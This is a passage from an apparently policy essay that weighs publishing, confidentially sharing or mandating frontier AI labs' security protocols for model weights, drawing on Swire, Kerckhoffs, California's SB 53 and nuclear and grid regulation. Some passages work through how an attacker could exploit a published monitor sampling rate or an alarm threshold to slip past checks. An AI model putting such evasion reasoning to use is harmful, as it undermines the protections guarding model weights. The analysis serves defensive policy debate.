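Outside readers may also notice mistakes in published protocols. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Government agencies that buy AI services can use the protocols to check their suppliers, and a regulator with a small staff can use them to see which companies deserve its attention.

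#### Vague documents

Readers can't usefully compare labs' protocols if the protocols don't commit the labs to anything definite. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses labs' safety work, told Transformer that most published protocols were "inadequate, barely better than nothing". The article also quotes an analyst who couldn't tell from OpenAI's published biology tests whether one of its models met the company's own definition of "high risk".

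This is an objection to weak drafting. A law can specify what a protocol has to contain, as these invented examples show:

| Vague promise | Promise a reader could check or quote back |
|---|---|
| We apply industry-leading security to our most capable models. | Once a model reaches Threshold B, we protect its weights against criminal groups and individual employees, on training clusters as well as customer servers. |
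| We regularly review our security. | An outside company tests these protections every year. We publish its name and its overall conclusion. |
| We may update this policy as needed. | We publish each change, and our reasons for it, before it takes effect. |

None of the promises on the right includes a network diagram or a list of known flaws. Bommasani and colleagues similarly distinguish between general information about risks, which they think companies can safely publish, and details of specific vulnerabilities. METR accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security. Critics dispute how much even general descriptions help an attacker.

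More detailed requirements also leave labs less of the flexibility that supporters value. A law that lists everything a protocol must cover begins to influence how a lab organises its safety work, even if the lab still chooses its own targets.

#### Readers who can't judge what they read

Most citizens don't know whether four layers of defence are enough, but they may not need to. Few people read company accounts, but analysts and journalists do, and other people rely on what they find. Bommasani and colleagues expect academics, journalists and civil society groups to do similar work on AI, partly because governments have limited resources.

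But even an expert can't tell from a document whether the controls it describes work. Anthropic made a similar point when it objected that RAND had assessed its security without access to its internal systems. Better drafting can't solve this, because the evidence is inside the company and some of it has to stay there. Bommasani and colleagues accept this limit, and describe transparency as a foundation for accountability that often needs independent verification as well. In their view, publication gives an inspector or an employee something to check the company's behaviour against.

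### Turning a promise into a legal duty

A lab that breaks a voluntary promise may embarrass itself without breaking any law. This matters for employees, who are often the only people able to notice the breach. Bommasani and colleagues note that whistleblower laws commonly protect people who report violations of the law. An employee who reports that a lab released a model without following its own protocol might therefore have no protection.

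Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a lab to lie about complying with its protocol. Suppose a lab promises in its published protocol that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval. An engineer discovers that dozens of researchers have been able to copy them alone for months, and that managers knew this when they certified that the lab was following its protocol. Under Anthropic's proposal, the engineer could report a false statement that breaks the law, rather than just a broken company rule as in a voluntary system, and existing whistleblower protections would apply. The report would also be easy to assess, because anyone could compare the engineer's findings with the published protocol.

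Other supporters wanted broader whistleblower protection. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested starting from the provisions in SB 1047, which covered reports of extreme risks as well as violations of the law. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that protection might extend to contractors, though companies would then need more reporting channels. The case for including them looks stronger after contractors at data-labelling companies gained access to one of Anthropic's restricted models in 2026.

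A ban on lying doesn't cover honest mistakes. Anthropic wanted enforcement to focus on "purposeful misconduct", which seems fair to companies but rewards those that don't check their work carefully. If Anthropic had certified that all its filters were working while it was mistakenly running contractors' traffic without them, the certificate would have been false without being a lie. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring labs to make reasonable checks before certifying anything.

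#### An incentive to promise less

Enforcement creates a harder problem. The more precise a promise is, the easier it is to prove that a company broke it, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. A lab that now aims to stop state hackers might publish a plan to stop only criminals and keep the stronger aim as an internal goal.

Specifying what a protocol must contain helps only up to a point. A law can require a lab to name the attackers it defends against, but if it also requires defenses against strong attackers, it becomes a security standard. Better drafting therefore can't answer this objection, which is to letting companies set their own targets. Anthropic's current policy recommends roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models but doesn't promise to reach it, which shows that a company can be open about its plans and still commit to less than it thinks is necessary.

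Supporters can reply that a low security target is useful information. If every lab publishes a plan that doesn't cover attacks by states, legislators know that voluntary effort stops short of defending against them. Pressure from customers and competitors may also raise some targets, although customers buying a cheap and capable model may not care much about who could steal it.

### Who pays, and who is exempt

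The direct cost of publishing should be low. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and that governments can cut the cost further by avoiding duplicate reports. To protect trade secrets, they suggest that companies publish what their competitors already know, which does them little commercial harm, and give more sensitive information only to the government, provided the government can keep it safe.

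Even a modest duty could be a burden for a company with ten employees, so serious proposals set a size threshold. Anthropic suggested, for example, around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. California applies its fuller duties to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the rules should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

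These thresholds answer the objection about small firms, but they don't fit the argument from theft well, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if a small company trained it. A revenue test can also miss a well-funded start-up that has yet to sell anything, which Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would catch. Bommasani and colleagues were wary of measures such as staff numbers for similar reasons. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model, and warned that a size test could also cover huge companies that are only experimenting with AI.

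A lab can estimate the amount of computing it will use in training before training starts, but that amount is a poor guide to risk because more efficient methods keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires. Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as a first filter to identify developers who need a closer look. Deciding which developers to cover is a drafting problem, and legislators will have to revise the criteria as the technology changes.

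A duty to publish protocols would fall on incumbents and exempt newcomers until they grow. Some critics suspect that large labs support AI regulation because it keeps out competitors, which is a reasonable suspicion in general but fits this proposal poorly. If a company that spends $1 billion a year on research had to spend $5 million on a protocol and the staff to maintain it, that would equal half a percent of its research budget. Incumbents would gain more if the duty later became a requirement for security that only they could afford.

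The First Amendment also complicates a duty to publish in the United States, because it restricts compelled speech. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to uphold such a duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and complying isn't too burdensome. A lab's list of the controls it uses should meet that test more easily than its opinion about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, so a careful drafter would ask mainly for facts.

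### Evidence for later rules

Supporters of a publication requirement disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they don't have to agree on that to support it. Anthropic argued that disclosures could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation was justified. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A publication law lets governments act early without settling questions that nobody can answer yet.

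Disclosure risks becoming a substitute for any other action, which some scholars call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments plan concretely how they will analyse the information and use it to make decisions. A law could, for example, require officials to review the protocols every year and report which dangers no company had promised to address. This would ensure that someone read the protocols, but it wouldn't make a legislature act on the report.

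By 2026 some of the most prominent supporters thought it was time to go beyond transparency laws. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois, but that the risks were now clear enough to justify binding regulation, including strong security standards for model weights. This is consistent with the original argument, which depended on the risks being uncertain. But his main evidence was the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, rather than anything regulators had learned from published protocols.

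Others still think disclosure laws are worth extending. Singer and colleagues call California's law a "critical first step" and want the state to build up independent assessment and get better information about serious incidents. In September, Gold (2026) reported that two Democratic and two Republican senators were introducing a transparency bill for certain AI companies, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Eight days before that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups had written to the Senate's leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" unless Congress paired it with binding standards.

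## The case for keeping security details confidential

Customers, researchers and legislators can use a published protocol to judge a lab, but people who want to steal the lab's models can read it too. Supporters of confidentiality would keep the details of a lab's defences inside the company or share them only with officials and auditors who promise not to pass them on.

### What an attacker could use

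An attacker who can read a description of a lab's defences can skip some reconnaissance without risking detection. Reconnaissance is the work of studying a network before breaking in, to find out which software the target runs, who administers it and which outside companies connect to it. Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, described it as the first step of an intrusion in a 2016 talk on state hacking. *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* (Schneier, 2016) lists the later steps, in which attackers install tools, move through the network and collect data. Reconnaissance takes time and can give an attacker away, because scans leave traces in logs and employees may report odd questions.

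An honest description of a lab's security also reveals its weak points. Suppose a lab writes that its monitoring covers two of its three training clusters and will reach the third in June. Attackers then know to target the third cluster before June.

Facts that reveal little on their own can reveal a lot together, which intelligence agencies call the mosaic effect. For example, a lab's job advert might name the product it uses to manage access, a conference talk might include a screenshot of an approval request, and an engineer's online profile might mention running the team that approves those requests. Someone who combined these facts could send the right person a convincing fake request. This argument is hard to limit, because almost any fact could be useful to an attacker when combined with others. Taken to its limit, it would rule out job adverts as well as protocols. It is more practical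 for the lab to check each planned disclosure against everything it has already published.

Publishing security details can also expose trade secrets. The way a lab isolates a cluster may reveal how it trains its models, and its list of tests may reveal what it is working on. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats secrecy from competitors separately from secrecy from attackers, because the two involve different considerations. In practice a lab can easily confuse them, or cite security when it mainly wants to avoid embarrassment.

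Supporters of confidentiality can still want labs to be accountable. A lab could describe its defences in full to a government agency or an auditor, who would tell the public only the conclusion. This could provide better accountability than publication does, because the agency or auditor could ask to see evidence for claims that the public would have to take on trust.

### Who has made the argument

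The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed California's SB 53 in August 2025. It warned in *Senate Bill 53* (2025) that publishing detailed risk assessments and mitigations risked "creating a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". It gave no example of an attacker who had used a published protocol, although labs had been publishing protocols for almost two years.

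The association also opposed the bill's requirement for independent audits, partly because auditors would need access to confidential information and perhaps to the models themselves. It preferred that companies assess themselves. Opposing both publication and audits means asking the public to trust the labs, which is much harder to defend than confidentiality alone.

Other industry groups rarely mentioned attackers. In *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), nine signatories, including the Business Software Alliance, objected to the liability rules, audits and delays in New York's frontier AI bill. In *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), the Consumer Technology Association objected to the bill's scope and its effect on open models, and cited a shortage of qualified auditors. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, argued that the bill's transparency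 rules wouldn't make open models more secure and would distract developers from existing work on risks. None of these objections depends on the claim that publication helps thieves. That claim may still be right, but it wasn't the industry's main reason for opposing these laws.

California's legislators did move some information out of public view. In July 2025, SB 53 required labs to describe "in specific detail" how they secured unreleased weights and to publish their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). By September, the bill required labs to describe only how they approached these subjects and to send summaries of the internal assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The committee said in its September analysis that the changes responded to opponents'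 concerns, but it didn't specify whether security was one of them.

Most supporters of publication also accept some secrecy. Anthropic, for example, campaigned for a disclosure law and redacts parts of its own reports. The practical disagreement is about how much detail to withhold and who should decide.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Computer security has a well-known argument against secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Many programmers say more bluntly that there is no security through obscurity.

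The principle works because keys are easier than designs to keep secret and to replace. Everyone who uses or builds a cipher may learn its design, and replacing it can take years, while a key is short, few people need it, and its owner can change it in moments. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of RSA, a widely used encryption method. Its inventors published how it worked, and cryptographers trusted it because years of public attempts to break it had failed. Someone who stole one user's key still couldn't read another user's messages.

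Cryptographic keys are also much harder to guess than details of a lab's security. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a lab's secret is which of 20 servers controls access to its weights, an attacker has 20 possibilities to try.

Labs have good reason to design security that holds even when attackers know how it works. Engineers take their knowledge of the defences with them when they move to competitors, and contractors and cloud providers also know parts of the system. If a lab would lose its weights because a former employee described its approval process, that process is badly designed.

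Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing a system, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the design. A lab can build defences that would survive publication and still prefer that attackers start with less information. Publication makes a cipher stronger because outsiders can test it on their own computers, but they can't lawfully attack a lab's private network to see whether its controls work. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), a critic named Barry Fitzgerald points out that free-software advocates ask for openness about programs people distribute to others, but don't ask organisations to publish how their private systems work.

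Some defences also have no equivalent of a key. A decoy weight file works only while an intruder can't tell it from the real one. If attackers learn who approves access requests, they can bribe or threaten those people, and the lab can't replace its staff as easily as it can change a password. Secrecy helps such defences, though how much and for how long remains an open question.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

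Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, tried to answer that question in general terms. He began from two slogans that cannot both always be right: "no security through obscurity" and the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. This produces four cases:

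| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already easy to find | Open source: publish, so that others can find and fix flaws |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders who need it and try to keep it from attackers |

Disclosure helps defenders most when many people use the same system and no one can order them all to fix it. A company that sells software to millions of customers can't warn them about a flaw without attackers hearing too. A lab fixing its own network is more like a military, because it knows who its engineers are and can tell them what to change. But other labs and cloud providers may have the same weakness, and they can't fix it if nobody tells them.

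Secrecy hinders attackers more the longer it lasts. Swire compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but others will then walk around it. Secrecy loses its value quickly when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell each other what they learned. Attacks on firewalls and popular software meet all three conditions. Swire noted that even in 2001 the US military reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

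An intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists or where it is. Swire therefore thinks surveillance should usually stay secret, even where other computer defences don't need to. The same reasoning applies to a lab's monitoring and decoys.

#### What a secret is worth

In a hypothetical attack, an intruder inside a lab's network needs to reach one of 20 servers. If the lab has published which one, the intruder can go straight to it. Otherwise the intruder tries them in random order, and each wrong server has a 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack.

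The intruder's chance of reaching the right server without an alarm is then (1 − 0.9²⁰) ÷ (20 × 0.1), or about 44 percent. If each wrong server has a 30 percent chance of setting off the alarm, that chance falls to about 17 percent. Secrecy can therefore help a lot, but only when the alarms work, because without them the intruder always finds the server eventually.

If the intruder can come back after every alarm and remembers which servers to avoid, finding the right one takes an average of 9.5 wrong attempts. These cause an average of 9.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 alarms, so keeping the right server secret adds about one failed break-in for a persistent attacker.

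#### Applying the model to a lab

Secrecy does little to protect a lab's outer defences, such as login pages and staff email, because anyone can easily probe them remotely. It can do more to protect the systems around the model weights, because few attackers get that far and each attempt may alert the lab to the rare software flaw or planted employee they relied on.

Swire and the security specialist Dave Aitel argued over a similar distinction in 2004. Aitel objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as it takes to break it. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes Swire's reply that this isn't always possible when the program runs on someone else's system. The servers that hold a lab's model weights fit Swire's description well, although an attacker who has taken over an employee's account may have plenty of time to explore.

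Intelligence services probably share less with other attackers than criminals do, but they can retain what they learn from one operation to the next. Swire wrote in 2001 that anyone facing a determined and competent adversary should assume the adversary knows every known flaw in their defences. Secrecy is more effective at delaying less skilled hackers, because many of them follow instructions and give up when a step fails.

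A lab that applies this model to itself may get it wrong. The Shostack + Friends Blog criticised Swire for underestimating how hard it is to know what attackers learn from each attempt. Defenders who underestimate what attackers have learned may think a secret will last for weeks when attackers already know it. Labs also have an incentive to favour secrecy, because it protects their reputation as well as their weights. Swire argued that government agencies and companies with market power tend to hide more than is good for society.

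### Why AI may be different

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply similar reasoning to AI research that people could misuse. They wrote the paper after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2. Critics of the delay often borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the developer time to fix them.

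Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this custom works for software because attackers can often find a flaw themselves, so keeping it secret delays them only briefly. The developer can also usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically.

Even for software, publication can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it increased the risk of a first attack. This is good evidence for withholding exact technical details until a fix is ready, but weak evidence against publishing a protocol, which rarely contains anything an attacker can use directly.

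Vulnerabilities outside software are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Learning how to enrich uranium does not help engineers build better shelters. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often hard to defend against because it exploits normal human behaviour. Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than with computer security research.

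Their conclusion applies most directly to a protocol's threat models and tests. A report that a model helped novices with a particular step in making a pathogen could guide someone with bad intentions, but reading it wouldn't enable doctors to develop a vaccine. The conclusion applies less well to the security of model weights, where one company controls most of the system. A lab can correct a wrong setting in a day and describe the mistake afterwards, but a weakness in its chips or buildings is more like the master-key problem, because the lab might need years to fix it.

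#### Who gains most

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers skilled enough to use published information but not to discover it themselves. On RAND's scale, an amateur would struggle to use a map of a lab's network, while a top-priority state operation could probably get one without help. Criminal syndicates and less capable governments would probably gain the most.

Arguments for confidentiality often focus on the strongest states, but secrecy is least likely to keep information from them, although it may still slow them down and make them take more risks. Labs also need to stop weaker attackers, and AI tools may let those attackers use details they wouldn't have understood before. Supporters of publication therefore can't dismiss the problem by arguing that China will find out anyway.

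Individual researchers sometimes justify publication by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and suggest asking what policy would be best for the whole field. That is the right question for a legislature, because its rules apply to every large lab at once. Shevlane and Dafoe also acknowledge that openness helps outsiders hold labs accountable, a benefit their framework deliberately leaves out.

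### One control at four depths

"Publish the security protocol" can mean very different things, so it is more useful to ask how much detail each part should contain. The invented statements below use the example of a rule that one person cannot get access to model weights without another's approval.

| Depth | What the lab could publish | What the public gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
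| Goal | "No one can copy our weights alone." | A promise to quote back if the lab breaks it | Almost nothing |
| Class of attacker | "This should stop any single employee, or an outsider who has taken over one account. It may not stop two employees who work together." | A clear account of what the control covers and leaves out | Confirmation that the attack needs two people |
| Kind of control | "A second person must approve each request, access expires automatically, and an outside company tests the system every year." | Enough to compare labs and notice missing safeguards | Some help with planning |
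| Exact configuration | "Requests go to these six people through this program. Access lasts four hours, and these two engineers can override the system." | Very little, because outsiders can't check it | Names to target, a program to imitate and a way around the rule |

A lab can safely publish its security goal alone, but readers will find it hard to use, because the lab can promise it without considering collusion or stolen accounts. Naming the class of attacker the lab defends against makes the promise much clearer. Attackers would learn from this that one accomplice isn't enough, but they would find that out anyway the first time a request was refused.

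Describing the kind of control, such as two-person approval, is more useful to both outsiders with good intentions and attackers. Experts can ask whether approvers read the requests or just click through them, and other labs can copy the idea. An attacker can prepare a plausible reason for a request. The additional risk seems small, since a competent attacker would already expect such a standard control. Anthropic has already published roughly this much about its own system.

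Publishing the exact configuration of a lab's security system does more harm than good. Knowing the approvers' names, for example, would help an attacker choose whom to deceive without helping a citizen or journalist decide whether the lab is secure. An inspector does need these details to find out whether the system works, so they belong in a confidential review.

This suggests publishing the first three depths and withholding the fourth, but some numbers fall between the third and fourth. An attacker who knows about a hardware cap of 10 megabits a second on outgoing data still can't exceed it, so the lab can usually publish the figure. But if an alarm goes off when an account sends more than 50 gigabytes in a day, someone who knows the threshold can send 49 gigabytes a day and take a 2-terabyte file in about 41 days without triggering it. A protocol might list both as "limits on outgoing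 data", but the alarm, like Swire's hidden camera, is less effective once attackers know the details.

Vague language can also hide details that would be fairly safe to publish. Critics of Anthropic's protocol have disputed whether "insiders" include the staff of its cloud providers. Defining the term would clarify what the company has promised, and customers could learn of any substantial gap. The definition might encourage an attacker to recruit from an excluded group, but a capable attacker would probably consider cloud staff anyway.

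### Admitting that states could get in

Admissions of weakness are harder to judge. A lab that writes "we cannot stop a capable state" discloses only the class of attacker it cannot stop, but it also tells those attackers that they may succeed. Anthropic made a version of this admission in its August 2026 Risk Report.

The strongest states probably learn little when a lab admits that its security is weak. RAND had already concluded in 2024 that no lab could reach SL5, and an intelligence service that wants a lab's weights can test the defences itself. A less capable government that had assumed the lab was too difficult a target might learn more, and could decide to fund an attempt. If only one lab admits its weakness, attackers may also choose it over an equally weak competitor that keeps quiet.

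The public gains much more from this statement than from most security disclosures. Customers can use it to decide what to trust the lab with, and governments can offer help. Outsiders have few other ways to find this out, because most such attacks stay secret. The admission therefore seems worth publishing. A law that applied to every large lab would avoid penalising the honest ones.

But the lab should keep the details behind the admission confidential while attackers can still use them. If its monitoring misses the cluster in a particular building, for example, the lab should tell an inspector immediately and the public after fixing the problem. It should also keep the date of a planned repair private if the date reveals how long a particular gap will remain open. It could still publish a broad deadline, such as protection against states by 2029, so that people can hold it to its promise.

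Shostack + Friends Blog (2013) proposed a compromise for organisations that want to reveal attacks they have detected. The defender would keep a random 20 to 50 percent of them secret and publish the rest at random times after cleaning up. An attacker who saw no report of their attack then couldn't be sure whether it had been detected. This could work for reports about attacks, but it would be a poor rule for known weaknesses, because the lab might never disclose the most serious one.

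Some of Anthropic's disclosures come close to revealing too much. For example, it published the 0.2 percent sampling rate of its more thorough monitor, and an attacker could use that rate to work out the odds of avoiding a check. Anthropic could have waited to publish this figure until it had increased the rate, which would have been safer and almost as informative.

### The costs of telling only the government

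Disclosing security details confidentially to an agency avoids public exposure, but it creates another copy of them. An agency that holds the exact security arrangements of every leading lab would be an attractive target, because a foreign intelligence service could study all the labs by breaching that agency alone. The suspected Chinese breaches of CIA and FBI networks suggest that even agencies used to handling secrets may not keep such a collection safe.

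California's bill tried to limit this risk. The Office of Emergency Services would receive summaries of labs' internal risk assessments, let only staff with a specific need see them, and protect them from unauthorised access. Summaries are safer to store than network plans, but less useful for checking whether a control works. An official could partly avoid this trade-off by reading the detailed records at the lab without taking a copy.

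The public also has to trust the agency. California exempted the confidential reports from its public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them. The state publishes combined information about safety incidents that doesn't identify the labs involved. Citizens therefore can't tell whether officials understood a report, asked for changes or left it unread. Swire's warning about agencies that hide too much also applies, especially if the agency's own failure to act would embarrass it.

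A confidential channel can also leave out the most important information. In July 2025 California's bill would have required labs to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The Business Software Alliance objected that this would include a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access but did no harm. By September the definition covered unauthorised access or theft only if it led to death or injury. Legislators could have excluded harmless mistakes without excluding theft. Under the narrower definition, a lab that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model would not have to report it as unauthorised access, even in confidence, until someone was hurt.

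Sharing information privately can deter attacks as well as avoid public exposure. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* describes a paper by Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith, who argue that some attackers will avoid a company if they know it shares attack data with other companies or the government. Once the company has warned others, an expensive attack method may stop working elsewhere. This should deter attackers who want to reuse a flaw in common software, but it may do less to deter a state that wants one lab's weights badly enough to lose the method.

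An agency can make confidential review more accountable by publishing its conclusions. It could report, for example, that four of the six labs it inspected would probably stop a criminal syndicate and that none would stop a major state. The public would learn more about the labs' actual security from this than from their six published protocols, and attackers would learn little about how to get in. But an agency that buys AI from these companies, or wants them to stay ahead of foreign competitors, may be reluctant to publish bad results.

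## The case for binding standards and outside inspection

Some people think that publishing security protocols, or showing them to officials in confidence, is too weak. A lab with a poor plan can publish it in full, keep every promise in it and still have its model weights stolen. An agency can report honestly on a lab's security only if it has the right to inspect the lab, and its report changes little if the lab can ignore it. These critics therefore want the government to set a minimum level of security, send inspectors to check it, and stop labs that fall short.

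Anne Neuberger said in December 2026 that labs should be required to do more. Her view deserves some weight because, according to Mehta, she once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for standards set by the government instead of the companies, and for mandatory, independent audits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* partly agrees, arguing that governments should require AI developers, and the companies that host their models, to secure the systems they control. A general duty like that is much easier for a lab to accept than a specific level such as SL4.

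### Why labs may not do enough alone

Labs already have reasons to protect their weights, which are valuable property, and many have the money and skill to do it. But the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) warns that a lab may hold back if it believes its competitors aren't making the same investment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally advanced labs are each considering a set of strict controls. The controls cost a lab $0.5 billion a year and save it $1 billion in expected losses from theft. They also slow research, so a lab that adopts them alone loses $2 billion of business to the other. The table shows one lab's yearly gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with neither lab adopting them.

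| | The other lab adopts the controls | The other lab doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab adopts them** | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| **This lab doesn't** | +2 | 0 |

Each lab does better without the controls whatever the other one does, so neither adopts them and both end up with a payoff of 0. A rule that binds both would leave each of them $0.5 billion better off, but only if it covers every significant competitor. If a foreign competitor outside the rule took $1 billion of business from each lab, both would be $0.5 billion worse off than with no rule.

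Supporters also argue that no company can match a state on its own. The SL5 Task Force similarly thinks labs may need government help to meet parts of its draft standard. It also wants labs to start preparing now, because they can't add secure buildings or suitable chips once the need is urgent. This supports binding standards only if labs won't start voluntarily.

Finally, a document can't prove that the security it describes exists, as many supporters of publication accept. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone isn't enough and that auditors need access to information the public can't see. Its co-authors include Dean Ball, who also campaigned for transparency rules.

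### How a mandatory regime would work

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry. They then sketched three regimes for AI and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

| Approach | Who has to comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
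|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a government agency | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Condition for selling to the federal government | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Nobody | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and no country has tried the first option on AI labs. Under that option, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Department of Commerce. The process would have five steps:

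1. A developer registers its model and assesses its own security.
2. The institute assigns the model to a risk tier.
3. The developer submits a security plan that fits the tier.
4. The institute reviews the plan, inspects the sites and decides whether to approve it.
5. The developer files quarterly risk reports and reports incidents, while the institute continues to audit it and government hackers test its defences.

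A developer that failed an inspection would first have to agree on a plan to fix the problem. The institute could then impose rising fines, name the company publicly and finally suspend its operations. Suspension matters most for a rich lab, which might treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

It is difficult to choose what should trigger each level of protection. Mitch and colleagues suggest tiers based on the amount of computing used in training. That amount is only a rough guide to danger, but a lab can estimate it in advance and have the right protection in place when it saves the first copy of the weights. A capability test measures danger more directly, but it can only be run once the weights exist. A sensible law could use both, setting a provisional level based on planned computing and then raising or lowering it based on test results.

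An unsigned proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), puts more emphasis on inspection. It has three main parts:

- **A common hazard scale.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards for each. The models are the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.
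- **Examiners inside the labs.** Federal staff would work at the companies that build the most advanced models, as they already do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check protection against theft while a model was still in development.
- **Liability.** Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems could face penalties. This part deals mainly with AI for military and intelligence use.

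Permanent examiners could notice that a lab had moved model weights to a less secure cluster last week, which an annual audit might miss. But they might grow close to the people they inspect. The proposal doesn't specify what examiners could do if a lab refused to fix a weakness, so a law based on it would have to add a power to stop work.

Another plan, proposed in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would build directly on published protocols by setting binding federal standards for them. The standards would define what counts as adequate, add independent checks, and give the government a view of models that labs use only internally. A lab could still choose its own methods, but it could no longer meet its legal duty by promising very little.

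#### What only a state can supply

Labs can use private background checks to find a criminal record or a false degree, but they can't search an intelligence agency's files for a candidate's contacts with foreign spies. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving labs more access to government vetting programmes. The regime could make such vetting compulsory for the few people who can copy weights.

Governments also learn about attacks that companies never see. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the NSA extend its existing threat-detection partnerships to AI developers and the data centres that hold their weights. An agency that had watched a foreign intelligence service break into a defence contractor could warn a lab about the same method, though it might have to withhold some details to protect its sources.

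The government may help most by testing labs' defences. A lab can hire private hackers, but they lack a spy agency's secret tools and can't lawfully try everything a foreign government would. A government team could try to steal a dummy file with the same size and protection as the real weights. This would test whether the defences work together, which a checklist can't do.

A lab can pass one test and still be unsafe. If a government team has a one-in-five chance of exploiting a particular weakness, it will fail to do so in a single exercise 80 percent of the time. It will fail in all of five independent exercises about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Inspectors therefore need to examine the individual controls as well.

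### Lessons from nuclear plants and the power grid

Two American regimes already combine public requirements with secret site plans. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the security of civilian reactors. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), sets the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for protecting the computer systems that run the power grid.

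| | Nuclear plants | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The NRC | NERC drafts them, industry members vote, and FERC approves them |
| What the public can read | A general description of the attackers and the required types of protection | The full text of the standards |
| What stays secret | The size and weapons of the assumed attack force, and each plant's security plan | Network diagrams, lists of critical systems and other evidence about each site |
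| Who inspects | NRC staff, some of whom work at the plants | Regional organisations, and sometimes FERC |
| What happens on failure | Prompt repairs, fines or shutdown | Repair plans and fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day |

#### Nuclear security

The NRC's rules are built around a "design basis threat", the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. In 2025, the public rules described attackers who were well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and possibly helped by an insider. Plants also had to prepare for vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Anyone could read this description, but only authorised people knew how many attackers to expect and what they would carry.

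Each plant turns these requirements into its own plan, including where the guards stand and how they would respond. Inspectors see the plan and watch it in action. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to reach vital equipment and simulate destroying it. The NRC sends Congress a public summary of its security inspections each year, but keeps the details of a plant's weaknesses secret.

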